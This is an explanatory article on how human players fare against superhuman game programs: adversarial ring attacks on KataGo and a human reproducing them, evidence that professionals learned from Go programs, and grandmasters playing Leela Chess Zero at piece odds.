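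The win at one visit shows that a person can understand the gift attack, but the opponent was not superhuman, since with so little search KataGo mostly plays its network's first choice. When Pelrine tried the attack against more search, he could still build the right shapes, but KataGo didn't offer the gift. The attack requires KataGo to search that part of the board enough to choose a move there, but not enough to find what happens next. If there is a more valuable move elsewhere, KataGo plays that instead. Pelrine would have had to balance KataGo's estimates of the value of moves across the whole board, which the trained attacker can probably do much more precisely than a person.

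The continuous attack was the hardest for him to copy. He built the unusual shape inside the ring and surrounded the ring from outside, but in many games KataGo defended in time. In the game he won, he added a trick that the trained attacker doesn't seem to use. His move 277 looked like an ordinary threat to cut off a tail of stones attached to the ring, but it also filled one of the ring's liberties. KataGo gave up the tail, which still left it well ahead, and then missed its last chance to save the ring. It made the same mistake when the researchers gave it 4,096 visits in the critical position.

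The large ring was much easier, even though KataGo searched eight times as much. Pelrine needed to make the group inside the ring big, but not so big that KataGo could invade it or connect the ring to its other stones. He also gave his surrounding groups plenty of liberties, so that KataGo would have to look further ahead to find a way out. KataGo made one defensive move that suggested it had detected some of the danger, but Pelrine still walled off the ring and captured it on move 253.

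Pelrine probably found the repaired KataGo harder to beat than the old one. He lost his first two attempts at the large ring before winning the third. At his earlier rate of 14 wins in 15 games, the chance of losing the first two would have been 1 in 225. The comparison isn't fair, since he was learning a new version of the attack and the visit counts may have differed. Still, it suggests that the repair made the attack less reliable for a person. Three games are too few to show how often he would win with more practice.

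People can still defend against these attacks easily. Tseng and colleagues found that, for every defended network, someone who knew where the program was about to go wrong could get a better result by handing a few moves to an ordinary player. Against most of the ring attackers, an amateur could capture the group inside before losing the ring. KataGo still makes blunders that a much weaker player would avoid, but a person has to lead it into the right position to exploit them.

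### Are the obvious attacks now patched?

Nate Morse told Lantz in August 2026 that the most obvious attacks were "sort of patched" and that anyone who tried the ring against KataGo now would fail. He believes many other weaknesses exist, but most are probably harder for people to understand. The ring became famous partly because it was so simple. He also finds such attacks boring, because KataGo can train on any position it misjudges and the weakness will soon disappear.

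The published tests support part of this. KataGo learns to beat each attacker fairly quickly, and someone who copied the original attacker's games from 2023 would probably now lose. But researchers beat the repaired networks with new kinds of ring in 2023 and twice more by mid-2024, and Pelrine won with two of these new rings. Training on known examples did not teach KataGo to recognise rings in general, and Morse offered no test results to show that this has changed.

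KataGo has changed considerably since those tests. On 2 May 2024, the KataGo training project announced a larger type of network in its update log, describing it as "by far the strongest" for a given number of visits. Tseng's team did not attack it because their modified version of KataGo could not run the new design without more engineering work. Their May 2024 target was the best network of the older, smaller type.

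In the summer of 2026, KataGo also released transformer networks. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, an announcement from a company that sells Go analysis, promised much stronger analysis at nearly the same speed and fewer misreadings in complicated fights. That is a big improvement on the 2024 experiment, whose transformer was weaker than a convolutional network for the same computation. But the company reported no tests against ring attacks, and the 2024 transformer lost to them despite its design. The new networks may resist rings better because they are stronger or have trained on more examples, but the transformer design alone is not a good reason to assume so.

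In mid-2024 a person could still beat a repaired KataGo with a ring attack, but there is no comparable evidence for the networks of 2026. All of Pelrine's 2024 wins over KataGo were against the December 2023 network. That network was about six months old by the last win, on 4 July, and KataGo searched less in that game than it reportedly did against Shin. Shin's wins in 2026 don't show whether the attack still works, because he didn't try to exploit a known flaw.

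## Do people play better Go than they did before AlphaGo?

Professionals play the opening better now than they did before AlphaGo, as measured by strong programs, though part of this improvement comes from memorised moves. The evidence of improvement in the rest of the game is weaker. Shin Jin-seo may also have caught up with the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, but no match can test this, and the estimates depend on very few games.

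### Grading 71 years of moves

The main evidence comes from *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023). The researchers took professional games from 1950 to 2021 from Games of Go on Disk, a commercial archive, and graded the first 60 moves of each. They graded about 5.86 million moves in total, equivalent to some 98,000 games. According to Scientific American's *AI’s Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing*, they started with 1950 because the modern rules date from that year.

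For each position, KataGo ran 10,000 simulations and chose its own best move. The researchers then compared KataGo's estimate of the player's winning chance after that move with its estimate after the move the player actually made. The Decision Quality Index of the player's move is

$$\text{DQI} = 100 - (W_{\text{program}} - W_{\text{player}})$$

where both winning chances are percentages. Suppose KataGo's best move would give Black a 54% chance, but Black plays a move that leaves 51.5%. The move costs 2.5 percentage points and scores 97.5. If Black finds KataGo's choice on the next turn, that move scores 100. If Black then makes a mistake that costs 10 points, it scores 90.

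The median of these three scores is 97.5, and it would still be 97.5 if the mistake had cost 30 points. Shin and colleagues used each player's median score for each year, so their yearly results measure typical moves and are little affected by blunders.

They then estimated how each year differed from 1950, allowing for differences between players. ZME Science reported that the values stayed between about −0.2 and 0.2 before 2016 and exceeded 0.7 from 2018 to 2021. These are changes from the 1950 level. ZME Science called them median values of the index, but they can't be, because the index is usually close to 100. A typical opening move in 2018–2021 therefore lost at least 0.7 percentage points less than one in 1950, and nearly all of that improvement came after AlphaGo.

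This improvement is worth roughly one to two points of territory. The competitive Go player tuesdaybornwhale wrote in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* that a one-point mistake early in the game often lowers a program's estimate of the player's winning chances by 10 to 20 percentage points. Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so losing 0.7 fewer percentage points on each move adds up to 21. The conversion is crude, since medians don't add up exactly. One or two points can easily decide a game between two professionals, but they are a small fraction of the 18.5-point head start Shin Jin-seo needed against KataGo.

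### New moves, and whether they were good

Shin and colleagues also measured novelty. They defined a game's novel move as the first one that makes its sequence of moves from the start different from every earlier game in the archive. They subtracted that move's number from 60, so a game that became new on move 9 scored 51 and one that became new on move 15 scored 45. Scores had been drifting down as the archive accumulated more sequences. After 2016 and 2017 they rose sharply because players were leaving known sequences earlier.

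ZME Science reported that the share of games with novel strategies rose from 63% in 2015 to 88% in 2018. These percentages must be based on a stricter test of novelty than the definition above, because 99% of sequences in the archive were already new by move 21. ZME Science does not explain the test, so the direction of the change is more informative than the exact figures.

The team then asked whether novel moves were good. The table shows their estimates in percentage points of winning chance, with ordinary moves before AlphaGo's win over Lee set to zero.

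| Type of move | Before the win | After the win |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | +0.60 |
| Novel | −0.61 | +0.50 |

After AlphaGo, the decision quality of novel moves improved by 1.11 points and that of ordinary moves by 0.60, though novel moves were still slightly worse than ordinary ones. Scientific American wrote that novel moves contributed more to decision quality in this period than known moves did, which is true only of the improvement.

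The paper's title suggests that novelty made people better, but the researchers left open whether it caused any of the improvement. Each game has only one novel move by this definition, so such moves account for about 3% of the total improvement over 60 moves. A novel move could also help indirectly by leading to positions that the player understands better, but the estimates don't show this.

### How much is memorised?

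Players can improve their opening scores by memorising a program's usual sequences, and they have clearly done a lot of this. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The dual edges of AI*, studied the first eight alternating moves in each corner in professional games from 2003 to 2021. Before February 2017, when the first strong program became publicly available, the four most common patterns made up 8 to 13% of those played. Afterwards their share rose to 37%. One pattern that professionals had almost never played reached 18.7% by itself.

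A standard measure of how concentrated players' choice of patterns is rose from about 0.005 to 0.05, roughly as if they had gone from choosing equally among 200 patterns to choosing equally among 20. The best players converged most. In 2021, the ten most common patterns made up 66.8% of those that the top tenth of players started, compared with 52.6% for the bottom tenth. Novelty could still rise, because a pattern can be new to a 70-year archive and also common that year. Players also spent less time on these patterns and more on later moves, much as Shin Jin-seo did when he played a memorised joseki in his second game against KataGo.

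Shin and colleagues concluded that memorisation could not explain the whole improvement. About 40% of the human moves matched KataGo's first choice, but when the team removed these, the remaining moves showed a similar improvement. Moves 21 to 50 also showed one, although by then almost every game had diverged from those in the archive. So did moves made right after an opponent had departed from KataGo's choice.

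According to tuesdaybornwhale, these tests are based on a misunderstanding of how Go players memorise moves. Players learn sequences for one corner at a time, and early in the game the corners hardly affect each other. In one of tuesdaybornwhale's practice games, the whole-board position was new from move 7, yet by move 36 both players had still played only moves they had memorised for that part of the board. Programs also often rate ten or more opening moves as about equally good, and players know many of them, so removing only KataGo's first choice leaves many memorised moves in the data.

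This is a convincing objection to the tests, but tuesdaybornwhale goes further and argues that programs have had minimal impact on human performance. That argument relies on tuesdaybornwhale's reading of an earlier paper (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021) as showing that the improvement stopped at move 60. But *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* counted each player's moves separately and found improvement up to a player's 50th move, which is about move 100 of the game. Few corner sequences last that long, so at least some of the improvement probably came from better decisions in unfamiliar positions.

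The earlier paper found no improvement in each player's 51st to 140th moves. These cover roughly the second half of a professional game, which lasts about 216 moves on average, counting both players. The data ended in March 2020, less than two and a half years after players first had free access to strong programs that showed their analysis. Players may have improved at the later stages since then.

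### Who learned from programs?

The 2021 paper also gives the best evidence that programs caused the improvement. It compared 1.3 million moves by South Korean professionals across three periods. Before October 2017, players could study only AlphaGo's moves, and their own play hardly improved. Then the free program Leela Zero let them see the estimated chances of winning for several candidate moves and the predicted continuations, and after that their opening moves became much better.

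South Korean men have to serve 18 to 24 months in the military, and some players had no access to Go programs during that time. Shin and colleagues found that these players did not improve significantly after Leela Zero's release, while players with access did. The soldiers probably also had less time for Go, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of programs from the effect of practice. But it seems unlikely that the other players started to improve for unrelated reasons just after Leela Zero appeared.

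*How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) used Leela Zero to grade the first 30 moves of 24,973 games from 2015 to 2019. Before strong programs became public, the average human move lowered the player's chance of winning by 2.47 percentage points. Afterwards, that loss shrank by an average of 0.756 points, or about 30%. Mistakes of ten points or more, which the median in the 2023 study would miss, also became a third less common. The 2015 release of Crazy Stone, a program much weaker than professionals, had no such effect, so having another opponent to practise against was apparently not enough.

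Players under 27 improved more than older ones, and players in China and South Korea improved more than those in Japan, where interest in AlphaGo was lower. The weakest players improved slightly more than the strongest, by up to 49% compared with up to 45%. People have claimed online that the weakest professionals now play better than the strongest did before AlphaGo. This claim seems to come from a misreading of a graph in this research. The graph's line shows average move quality, and the band around it shows the uncertainty in that average, not the range of players' abilities.

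Younger players improved more than older players, mostly in the opening. The difference averaged 0.203 percentage points per move over the first 30 moves, but only 0.050 over the first 180. These averages imply a difference of about 0.02 points per move over moves 31 to 180, a tenth of that in the opening.

### Does a program reward players for copying it?

Under the index, a player who copies KataGo gets a perfect score even when KataGo is wrong, and one who finds a better move may lose marks. Nate Morse, the Go teacher, told Lantz that Shin Jin-seo has sometimes pointed out KataGo recommendations in his commentaries that he thinks are mistakes. The index would count his alternatives as errors unless KataGo changed its evaluation after analyzing them.

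This is a minor problem in the opening, because KataGo's judgment there is far better than any human's. A professional who matches it more often is very probably playing better moves. Choi and colleagues found a similar improvement using Leela Zero, which provides a partial check. But both programs learned by self-play, and the ring attacks showed that such programs can share blind spots.

Results against other people provide a check on players' improvement that doesn't rely on a program's evaluation of their moves. Choi and colleagues found that younger players, who learned more from programs, won 53.1% of their games against older opponents in 2015 and 2016, and 58.5% from 2017 to 2019. After the researchers allowed for other differences between the players, the younger group's chance of winning had risen by 2.4 percentage points. Better play in the first 30 moves accounted for about a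 fifth of this increase.

The index also makes mistakes at different stages of the game hard to compare. In an even position, a one-point error can lower a player's chance of winning by 15 percentage points, but a player with only a 10% chance can lose at most 10. Since games are usually closest at the beginning, the index gives opening mistakes too much weight. This doesn't affect a comparison of move 20 in 2015 and 2019, but it could hide improvement in late-game play, when one side is often nearly certain to win.

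### Openings, endgames and the fight in between

Hidden progress of this kind might explain why players and researchers disagree about the endgame. Shin Jin-seo credits programs with improving people's endgames as well as their openings, yet the 2021 paper found no improvement in the second half of the game. If a player is winning comfortably, a two-point endgame mistake barely changes the estimated winning chance, so a player who stopped making such mistakes would hardly score better. KataGo, whose point estimates are much more useful for studying endgames, was also only about a year old when the data ended. Shin's view is plausible, but it has less support than the claim about openings.

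In an interview that Choi and colleagues quote, he described how programs changed his training. Players used to replay a game together and discuss which move had lost it. Now a program immediately shows them how much a move reduced their chance of winning, and he said such discussions had become "almost meaningless". He also used programs to predict what opponents would play early in the game.

Morse thinks that top players memorise fewer long joseki now than they did before AlphaGo. In his view, they learned from programs that they can leave a standard pattern at almost any moment if another part of the board is more valuable. He said that players now need general opening principles more than exact moves, with exceptions such as the flying knife. This seems to conflict with the convergence that Choi and colleagues found, but they looked only at the first eight moves in a corner. Players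 may agree on those moves and then continue in different ways.

Morse and Shin Jin-seo both consider the middle game human players' main remaining weakness. Morse said that someone who starts a fight against a program has usually already lost without knowing it. Outside fights, the program mostly wins through a series of tiny gains. A player may make five moves that each lose a fifth of a point, and no commentator would call any of them a mistake. To avoid such losses, a player would need to judge the value of unfinished positions very precisely. A program can give the right value for a position afterwards, but it doesn't show how it arrived at the number, and the same position will probably never come up again. That may be why studying with programs has helped less in the middle game than in the opening.

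Morse also told Lantz that Shin Jin-seo is the strongest human player in history. Morse thinks the great players of the past, such as Go Seigen, could nearly hold their own against today's top 50 even without having studied with programs. If he is right, the general level of professionals has not risen much, and Shin Jin-seo is an exception.

### Would today's best player beat the AlphaGo of 2016?

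After the July 2026 match, a Reddit user quoted ratings of 3,060 for Shin Jin-seo and 3,040 for the AlphaGo that beat Lee. A lead of 20 Elo points would give Shin a 53% chance of winning an even game. The comment is the earliest known source of the comparison, and no known source explains how the two ratings were calculated.

The figures above don't come from the scales that researchers usually use, but those scales lead to a similar conclusion. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero paper rated the AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol at 3,739, and the paper that introduced the ring attack put the best human at 3,845. A lead of 106 points would give the human a 65% chance of winning.

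The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because DeepMind relied only on Fan Hui and Lee to link its ratings to human ratings. Lee won one game of five, which is consistent with a true winning chance anywhere from about 0.5% to 72%. AlphaGo could therefore have been anywhere from more than 900 Elo points ahead of him to 160 behind. Without knowing the true gap, nobody can say how much stronger than the Lee of 2016 a player must be to match AlphaGo.

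Human ratings depend only on differences in strength between players, so they can't measure an improvement that everybody shares. They may therefore miss part of what professionals learned from programs, in which case Shin Jin-seo is stronger than his rating of 3,845 indicates.

Handicap games give another rough comparison. DeepMind claimed that AlphaGo Master was three stones stronger than the version that beat Lee. David Wu wrote in 2020 that KataGo was probably stronger than AlphaGo Zero, Master's successor. If so, the 2016 AlphaGo would need at least three stones against today's KataGo. Shin Jin-seo won two of three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap, which would make him about a stone stronger than the 2016 AlphaGo.

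The evidence for this comparison is limited. DeepMind's three-stone estimate covers only the gap between two programs. Shin Jin-seo played just three games against a KataGo with limited search, too few to show that a two-stone handicap made the match even.

Shin Jin-seo may also have an advantage because he has spent years studying the style of play that surprised Lee, while AlphaGo would be the same program as in 2016, with whatever weakness made it respond so badly to Lee's 78th move. Overall, he seems a slight favourite in an even game, but this evidence is also consistent with him winning only one game in five.

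Even a clear win over the 2016 AlphaGo would not mean that people were catching up with programs. If a human could draw level with that version after ten years, progress would still have been much slower than DeepMind's, which took about 19 months to publish AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo Zero beat the same version 100–0 and is rated 1,446 points higher on DeepMind's scale. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* notes that no human's rating has ever exceeded 3,900, against 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero, and concludes that people would lose every match. Self-play ratings probably exaggerate the gap, but the handicap results also show that the best programs remain far ahead.

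KataGo has kept training since then, so its lead over professionals in even games has probably grown, although they have improved too. The gap in handicap stones may not grow much more. If Morse is right that a perfect player would gain at most 14 points against KataGo, a program that played perfectly could give professionals only about one stone more than KataGo can, unless it was also better at getting them to make mistakes.

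## Has anything similar happened in chess?

Chess players still beat programs that start without a piece, but in fast games humans now need a much larger handicap than they did in early 2024. The last known human win against a strong program without a handicap was in April 2018, when Andrew Tang, an American grandmaster (the highest title in chess), beat an early version of Leela Chess Zero in a game with 15 seconds per side.

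Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program that uses AlphaZero's method. *GM Andrew Tang Defends Humanity Against Leela Chess Zero*, a report by Lichess, the free chess site that hosted the match, gave Tang's total as 4 points from 44 games, with one win and six draws. Under the Elo formula, that score corresponds to a rating gap of 400 points. Tang lost all six games that started with 5 or 15 minutes a side and drew three of the eight one-minute games. He scored his other two and a half points in a final set of 30 games, most of them at 15 seconds a side.

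Leela lost its one game because it had almost no time to search. On move 16, after less than a tenth of a second, it made a capture that let Tang win its queen with a simple tactic. Its policy network gave the losing capture a probability of 90% and Tang's winning reply only 10%, and the search was too short to correct either number. Lichess estimated that a quarter of a second would have been enough to avoid the blunder.

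That chance is unlikely to come again, because Leela was still early in its training and ran on a GTX 1060, a modest home graphics card. Hardly anyone has tried since, though, which partly explains the lack of later wins. According to *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024), for more than 20 years matches on even terms between people and programs had been too one-sided to interest players or spectators.

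### Games with a piece missing

Piece odds, in which the program starts without a knight, a rook or more and usually plays White, made the contest interesting again. A time limit of 15+10 gives each player 15 minutes for the game and 10 more seconds for every move. Games at around 3+2 are called blitz, those at 15+10 rapid, and those at 60+30 or longer classical.

Kaufman (2024) recalled in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* that the program Rybka played the former US champion Joel Benjamin in 2007 with a handicap of one pawn. In April 2020 a knight was still too much for a program to give a grandmaster in rapid chess. Doggers reported in *Smerdon Beats Komodo 5-1 With Knight Odds* that many experts had expected Komodo, then one of the strongest programs, to beat the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon easily. Smerdon wrote in *Knight Slays Dragon* that he lost the first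 game after blundering the extra piece back in the opening, but he won the other five. A later version, Komodo Dragon, did somewhat better in three matches against grandmasters, with 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses.

The table gives the main results since then, with the player's score first. Leela's developers released a version for knight odds in November 2023 and replaced it with a specially trained one in autumn 2024.

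| Date | Player | Program | Odds | Time limit | Player's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | David Smerdon | Komodo | knight | 15+10 | 5–1 |
| before November 2024 | grandmasters, three matches | Komodo Dragon | knight | 15+10 | 14–7 |
| 30 March 2024 | David Navara | Leela, first odds version | knight | 5+3, 3+2 and 3+1 | 7–3 |
| autumn 2024 | Aleksandr Lenderman | Leela, trained for odds | knight | 15+10 | 3–15 |
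| December 2024 | Awonder Liang | same | knight | 10+5 at first, mostly 3+2 | 4.5–9.5 |
| 25–27 January 2025 | Joel Benjamin | same | knight | 60+30 | 4.5–3.5 |
| 28 January 2025 | Fabiano Caruana | same | knight | 3+2 | 0.5–8.5 |
| May 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | same | knight | 3+2 | 2–14 |
| mid-2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | same | rook | 3+2 | 4.5–9.5 |
| 29 November 2025 | 17 players in Jerusalem | same | rook | 90+30 | 9–22 |
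| March 2026 | Jeffery Xiong | Leela | queen for a knight | 3+1 | 20–14 |

Most of these results come from the Leela project or from Larry Kaufman, an American grandmaster who helped develop Komodo and now runs Leela's odds versions on his home computers. He has an interest in their success, but the games are public on Lichess, and other people check them. For instance, Kaufman's (2024) forum post *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match* gave an anonymous Israeli player's score as 4.5–5.5. Uri Blass, a regular on the forum, looked up the games and found that one of the losses was a blitz game, so the rapid score was 4.5–4.5.

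Navara and Liang make the best comparison because Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) described them as almost identically rated, and both played some of their games at 3+2. At that time control, Navara scored 4.5 out of 6 in March 2024, and Liang scored 2 out of 10 in December. Under the Elo formula, those scores put Navara about 190 points above the program and Liang about 240 below it. The samples are tiny, but a swing of 430 points in nine months is too large to be only luck.

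Even stronger players have also lost most of their games. Caruana, then ranked second in the world, drew one of nine blitz games and lost the rest. Kaufman (2025), in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, reported that players in the world's top 50 had scored 4% in 80 games against the current version, without a win. Nakamura, playing with an extra knight, then won his first game, drew two and lost 13, including ten in a row. He had planned to play only three games but continued in the hope of a second win. The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025) observed that scoring two points out of 16 against a top program would be an achievement without that advantage.

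Some weeks later Nakamura tried again with an extra rook. He won two games, drew five and lost seven (Kaufman, 2025, *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*). He also had the first move, as White, in eight of the 14 games. He had expected the larger handicap to help more than it did.

### Why Leela became so good at odds

Ordinary programs are poorly suited to playing from behind because they assume that the opponent will find the best reply. Let *v*(*m*, *r*) be a program's expected score if it plays move *m* and the opponent replies with *r*. An ordinary program in effect gives each move the value of the worst reply it could meet:

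$$V_{\text{ordinary}}(m) = \min_r v(m,r)$$

A program that expects mistakes would, like the one trained to beat KataGo, weight each reply by its probability *p*:

$$V_{\text{odds}}(m) = \sum_r p(r \mid m)\, v(m,r)$$

Suppose a program must choose between two moves. Move A leaves it with an expected score of 2% after any reply. Move B loses at once to one brilliant reply but leaves 20% after any other. An ordinary program chooses A because it judges each move by the opponent's best reply. But if a human finds the brilliant reply 60% of the time, B is worth 8%. Although these numbers are invented, almost every decision in an odds game is of this kind, because a program that starts a rook down is lost against perfect play whatever it does.

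Blass gave an example from a game by Kaissa, a Soviet program of the 1970s. Kaissa, playing Black, could either give up a rook or move its king, which would allow a checkmate that began with a sacrifice. It gave up the rook, and Blass found that modern programs do the same. Brunetti (2024), in the same discussion, defended their choice, arguing that Black is still losing even if White misses the checkmate. Kaufman replied that giving up the rook amounts to resigning, while even a grandmaster might miss the combination. He preferred a 1% chance of saving the game to a 0.001% chance, and he is surely right if the opponent is human.

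Leela's first odds version used a setting called contempt, which makes the program evaluate positions as if its opponent were weaker. It played well without a knight but played worse with more pieces missing. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reported that when the bishops were gone, the network seemed to "hallucinate them back into existence" and neglected the weak pawns that resulted. The network had learned from normal games, which rarely included such positions.

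According to Marcogio9, the developers made the second version by having the contempt version play knight-odds games against an engine that imitates strong human players, then training the network further on those games. The new network could therefore learn which positions people handle badly, and it also needed fewer visits to choose a reasonable move. KataGo's handicap mode has the same purpose, but KataGo learned it by playing copies of itself, which don't necessarily make the mistakes a person would.

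More search may not always help a program of this type. Caleb Bash wrote in the discussion of Liang's match that the developers had to limit Leela's search to preserve its style. He gave no reason, but a deeper search probably gives more of its visits to the opponent's best replies, which would bring it closer to the ordinary way of choosing moves. The games against Benjamin suggest that the limit was too strict. Leela used 20,000 visits per move on the first day, when Benjamin won two games and drew one. The developers then raised the limit to 30,000, and Leela won one game and drew four. Blass (2025) quoted Kaufman's comment that the improvement could be a coincidence, which is easily possible with only five games at the higher limit.

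The program mostly plays to keep the game complicated. Kaufman argued that it should avoid equal exchanges against any opponent, because a deficit of 9 to 8 is less serious than one of 5 to 4. The English grandmaster Matthew Sadler, who commentated on Navara's match, described exceptions in *GM David Navara* (2024). In some games, Leela exchanged its opponent's most active pieces and then used its pawns to shut in the rest, since an extra knight is of little use if it has nowhere to go. It often sacrificed one or two more pawns along the way.

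### What extra time is worth

Longer time limits help the human much more than the program, partly because the program doesn't use the extra time. In their match, Benjamin had an hour plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela replied in about a second because of its visit limit. A longer time limit in these matches is therefore a second handicap, as it was in Shin Jin-seo's match with KataGo.

Navara's results worsened within a single day as the time limit got shorter. He won both games at 5+3 so easily that he shortened the limit himself to make the match more even. He then scored 4.5 out of 6 at 3+2 and half a point out of 2 at 3+1. Liang also did worse at faster limits in December. He won one and drew three of his four games at limits slower than 3+2, but he lost six and drew four of his ten games at 3+2.

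Even one extra second per move helps human players. In March 2026, Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to beat Leela over 30 consecutive blitz games in which the program started without its queen and the player without one knight. At first the players had either three minutes with no increment or two minutes plus one second a move. After 300 games, Leela had scored over 86% against the strongest entrants. Kaufman then allowed three minutes plus one second a move. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) noted that people needed more than 70 moves on average to win, so the extra second added more than a minute to their original three. Leela's performance rating fell by more than 100 points, though the players had also had more practice by then.

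Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster whose official blitz rating was above 2700, eventually won the prize with a total score of 20–14. He had lost more than he won on his first day. The runner-up, the international master Felix Xie, scored 25–32, and none of the other grandmasters or international masters came close to an even score at 3+1. (International master is the title below grandmaster.)

Whittington (2026, *Queen for Knight challenge*) objected that blitz results prove nothing because people make blind errors at that speed, and asked for games of at least 30 minutes. Kaufman answered that titled players won't play long games for small prizes, and that computer cheating is harder to detect at slower speeds. Both have a point. The blitz results are good evidence about blitz, and we can compare them from year to year because the time limit is the same, but they greatly exaggerate the handicap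 a player needs with time to think.

The Jerusalem tournament is the best evidence on longer games. Nineteen players met at a chess club and played 38 games against Leela at 90+30 for prize money. In 31 of those games the human had an extra rook, and the humans won 5, drew 8 and lost 18. The players with rook odds had International Chess Federation (FIDE) ratings from 1900 to 2463, while grandmasters usually have at least 2500. Leela played up to 12 games at once on a single graphics card.

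Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* put the program's performance in these games at 2321. With the same handicap, its performance against top-50 grandmasters at blitz, mostly 3+2, had been 2909. The difference of almost 600 points is an uncertain estimate of the effect of time, because the two groups of players were very different. In Jerusalem, 12 of the 17 players with rook odds were aged between 12 and 23, when ratings often lag behind real strength. If the players there were better than their ratings, Leela's true performance was higher and the effect of time was smaller.

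The same report compared the players' moves with those of Stockfish, a leading conventional program, using Lichess's accuracy score. Nobody won a game with an accuracy below 97%, and some players lost with 90 to 92%. An obvious blunder seldom decided a game. Leela usually reduced its disadvantage gradually until one serious error made the game close.

### Players who prepared for the program

Careful preparation helped Navara, as it later helped Shin. He played through more than 250 of Leela's knight-odds games by hand, because his chess software couldn't handle the unusual starting position, and worked out a solid way to develop his pieces. He also set himself five rules: keep his king safe, exchange queens when possible, keep the position simple and quiet, avoid permanent weaknesses, and watch the clock. Sadler thought Navara's openings gave Leela no chance to unbalance the early games.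 Shin followed much the same plan in his third game against KataGo.

A player with the username ArnieChipmunk took the opposite approach and looked for sharp openings. He noticed that the knight-odds version still followed ordinary opening theory, even in lines where the missing knight might make that theory unsound. His Lichess blog post, *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy*, describes how he chose the Philidor Countergambit, an eighteenth-century opening with a terrible reputation that he had written about in a 2020 article. Leela's moves allowed him to play a rook sacrifice that Paul Morphy, the great American player of the 1850s, had invented for this line. After several failures he won, though he needed dozens of moves to convert an endgame with three extra passed pawns.

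This is closer to Kellin Pelrine's wins over KataGo than to Navara's match, because the player kept trying until the program entered a position it misjudged. But Pelrine's method worked repeatedly in even games, whereas this player won once after many attempts with an extra knight, which is little evidence of how often the gambit works. Kaufman also updates the opening book that the odds versions use, so he could remove a line like this once people start to exploit it.

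In mid-2025, Pablo Ignacio Restrepo, a Colombian amateur, drew three blitz games against Leela, which played without its queen's rook. He blocked the position with pawns and then moved his king back and forth, in one game for more than 80 moves, until the same position had occurred three times. Leela often could not break through. According to the Leela project, the program also readily accepts a repetition when it is far behind, because it is configured for an opponent strong enough to score 50% with the handicap. The draws are an achievement for an amateur, but they don't show that an extra rook is enough to beat Leela, because Restrepo never tried to win.

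### Has the necessary handicap grown?

Something similar has clearly happened in blitz chess. In March 2024, Navara scored 75% against Leela with an extra knight at 3+2 (three minutes each, plus two seconds per move). By May 2025, the world's top 50 were scoring 4% with the same handicap and time limit, a shift of more than 700 Elo points in 14 months. Even an extra rook was no longer enough for them. Between February and December 2025, top-50 grandmasters with that handicap won 9 games against Leela, drew 11 and lost 39, mostly at 3+2.

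The change is also visible at larger odds. An early post, Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*, put the program's strength with queen-for-knight odds at about 2250 in Lichess ratings, which run higher than FIDE ratings. By March 2026, Kaufman estimated it at about 2800. The first figure is for rapid games and the second is for blitz, so part of the difference comes from the time limit.

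The value of a piece in chess is easier to state than the value of a stone in Go. The Leela project counts a knight as 3 points, a rook as 4.6 and a queen as 9, and estimates that each point changes the program's performance by about 70 Elo. Rook odds should therefore help a player by roughly 110 Elo more than knight odds. Nakamura's score improved from 12.5% to 32%, a gain of about 210 Elo. By the same estimates, playing White in odds chess is worth about another 100 Elo, and he had White in 8 of 14 games, which accounts for nearly 60 of the gain. The remaining 150 or so is fairly close to the prediction for such short matches. After Jerusalem the project lowered its value for a rook to about 4 points, which would explain why Nakamura found the extra material disappointing.

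The picture is less clear in rapid and classical games. Smerdon won 5–1 at 15+10 in 2020, and Lenderman lost 15–3 at the same time limit and odds in 2024, but they are different players and Lenderman's match was unofficial. Benjamin narrowly won at knight odds in long games. His FIDE rating was 2473, below his peak of 2620, so his score suggests that Leela was playing at about 2430. The report on Jerusalem estimated that a fair opponent in classical games would be rated around 2600 at knight odds and around 2400 at rook odds. The 2600 estimate has little support, since Leela played only two knight-odds games there, winning both.

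If 2600 is right, a player rated 2800 would still score about 76% with an extra knight and plenty of time. The people who follow these matches most closely seem to agree. Blass (October 2025) wrote in *at classical time control(assume for the discussion 90+30)* that Leela would lose to top players in classical games even at knight odds. He added that members of the Leela team expected it to beat those players at rook odds one day. No top-ten player is known to have played a serious classical match at either handicap.

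The handicap that programs can give has grown, but their lead in even games may not have grown as much. In *Komodo vs Smerdon*, Smerdon recalled that when he practised for his 2020 match, recent versions of Leela were much weaker than Komodo in odds games, although Leela was already one of the best programs at normal chess. Most of Leela's later improvement in odds games came from teaching it to play against people from a bad position. The general strength of programs probably contributed too, but the odds results don't show how much.

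In chess, training against imitations of human players turned a handicap that a well-prepared grandmaster could handle easily into one that was hopeless for the same class of player at the same speed, within a year. KataGo has had no comparable training, and nobody knows how many stones it could give if it did. The handicaps Go professionals now receive may partly reflect how little effort has gone into beating them at handicap Go.

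The latest challenge began on 21 March 2026. Leela played without its two knights, and the players had three minutes with no increment. To win the challenge, a player had to win at least ten games and finish ahead of Leela. Kaufman expected that this would again take someone who had been rated above 2700 or who played blitz at that level.

### Learning new ideas from AlphaZero

People can still learn from a program that beats them. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, tested this with four leading grandmasters. They first searched AlphaZero's network for patterns of internal activity that distinguished the lines it chose from inferior alternatives. Each pattern represented a possible concept, such as a type of plan. The researchers kept the patterns that another network could learn from examples and that seemed more typical of AlphaZero's games than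 of human ones.

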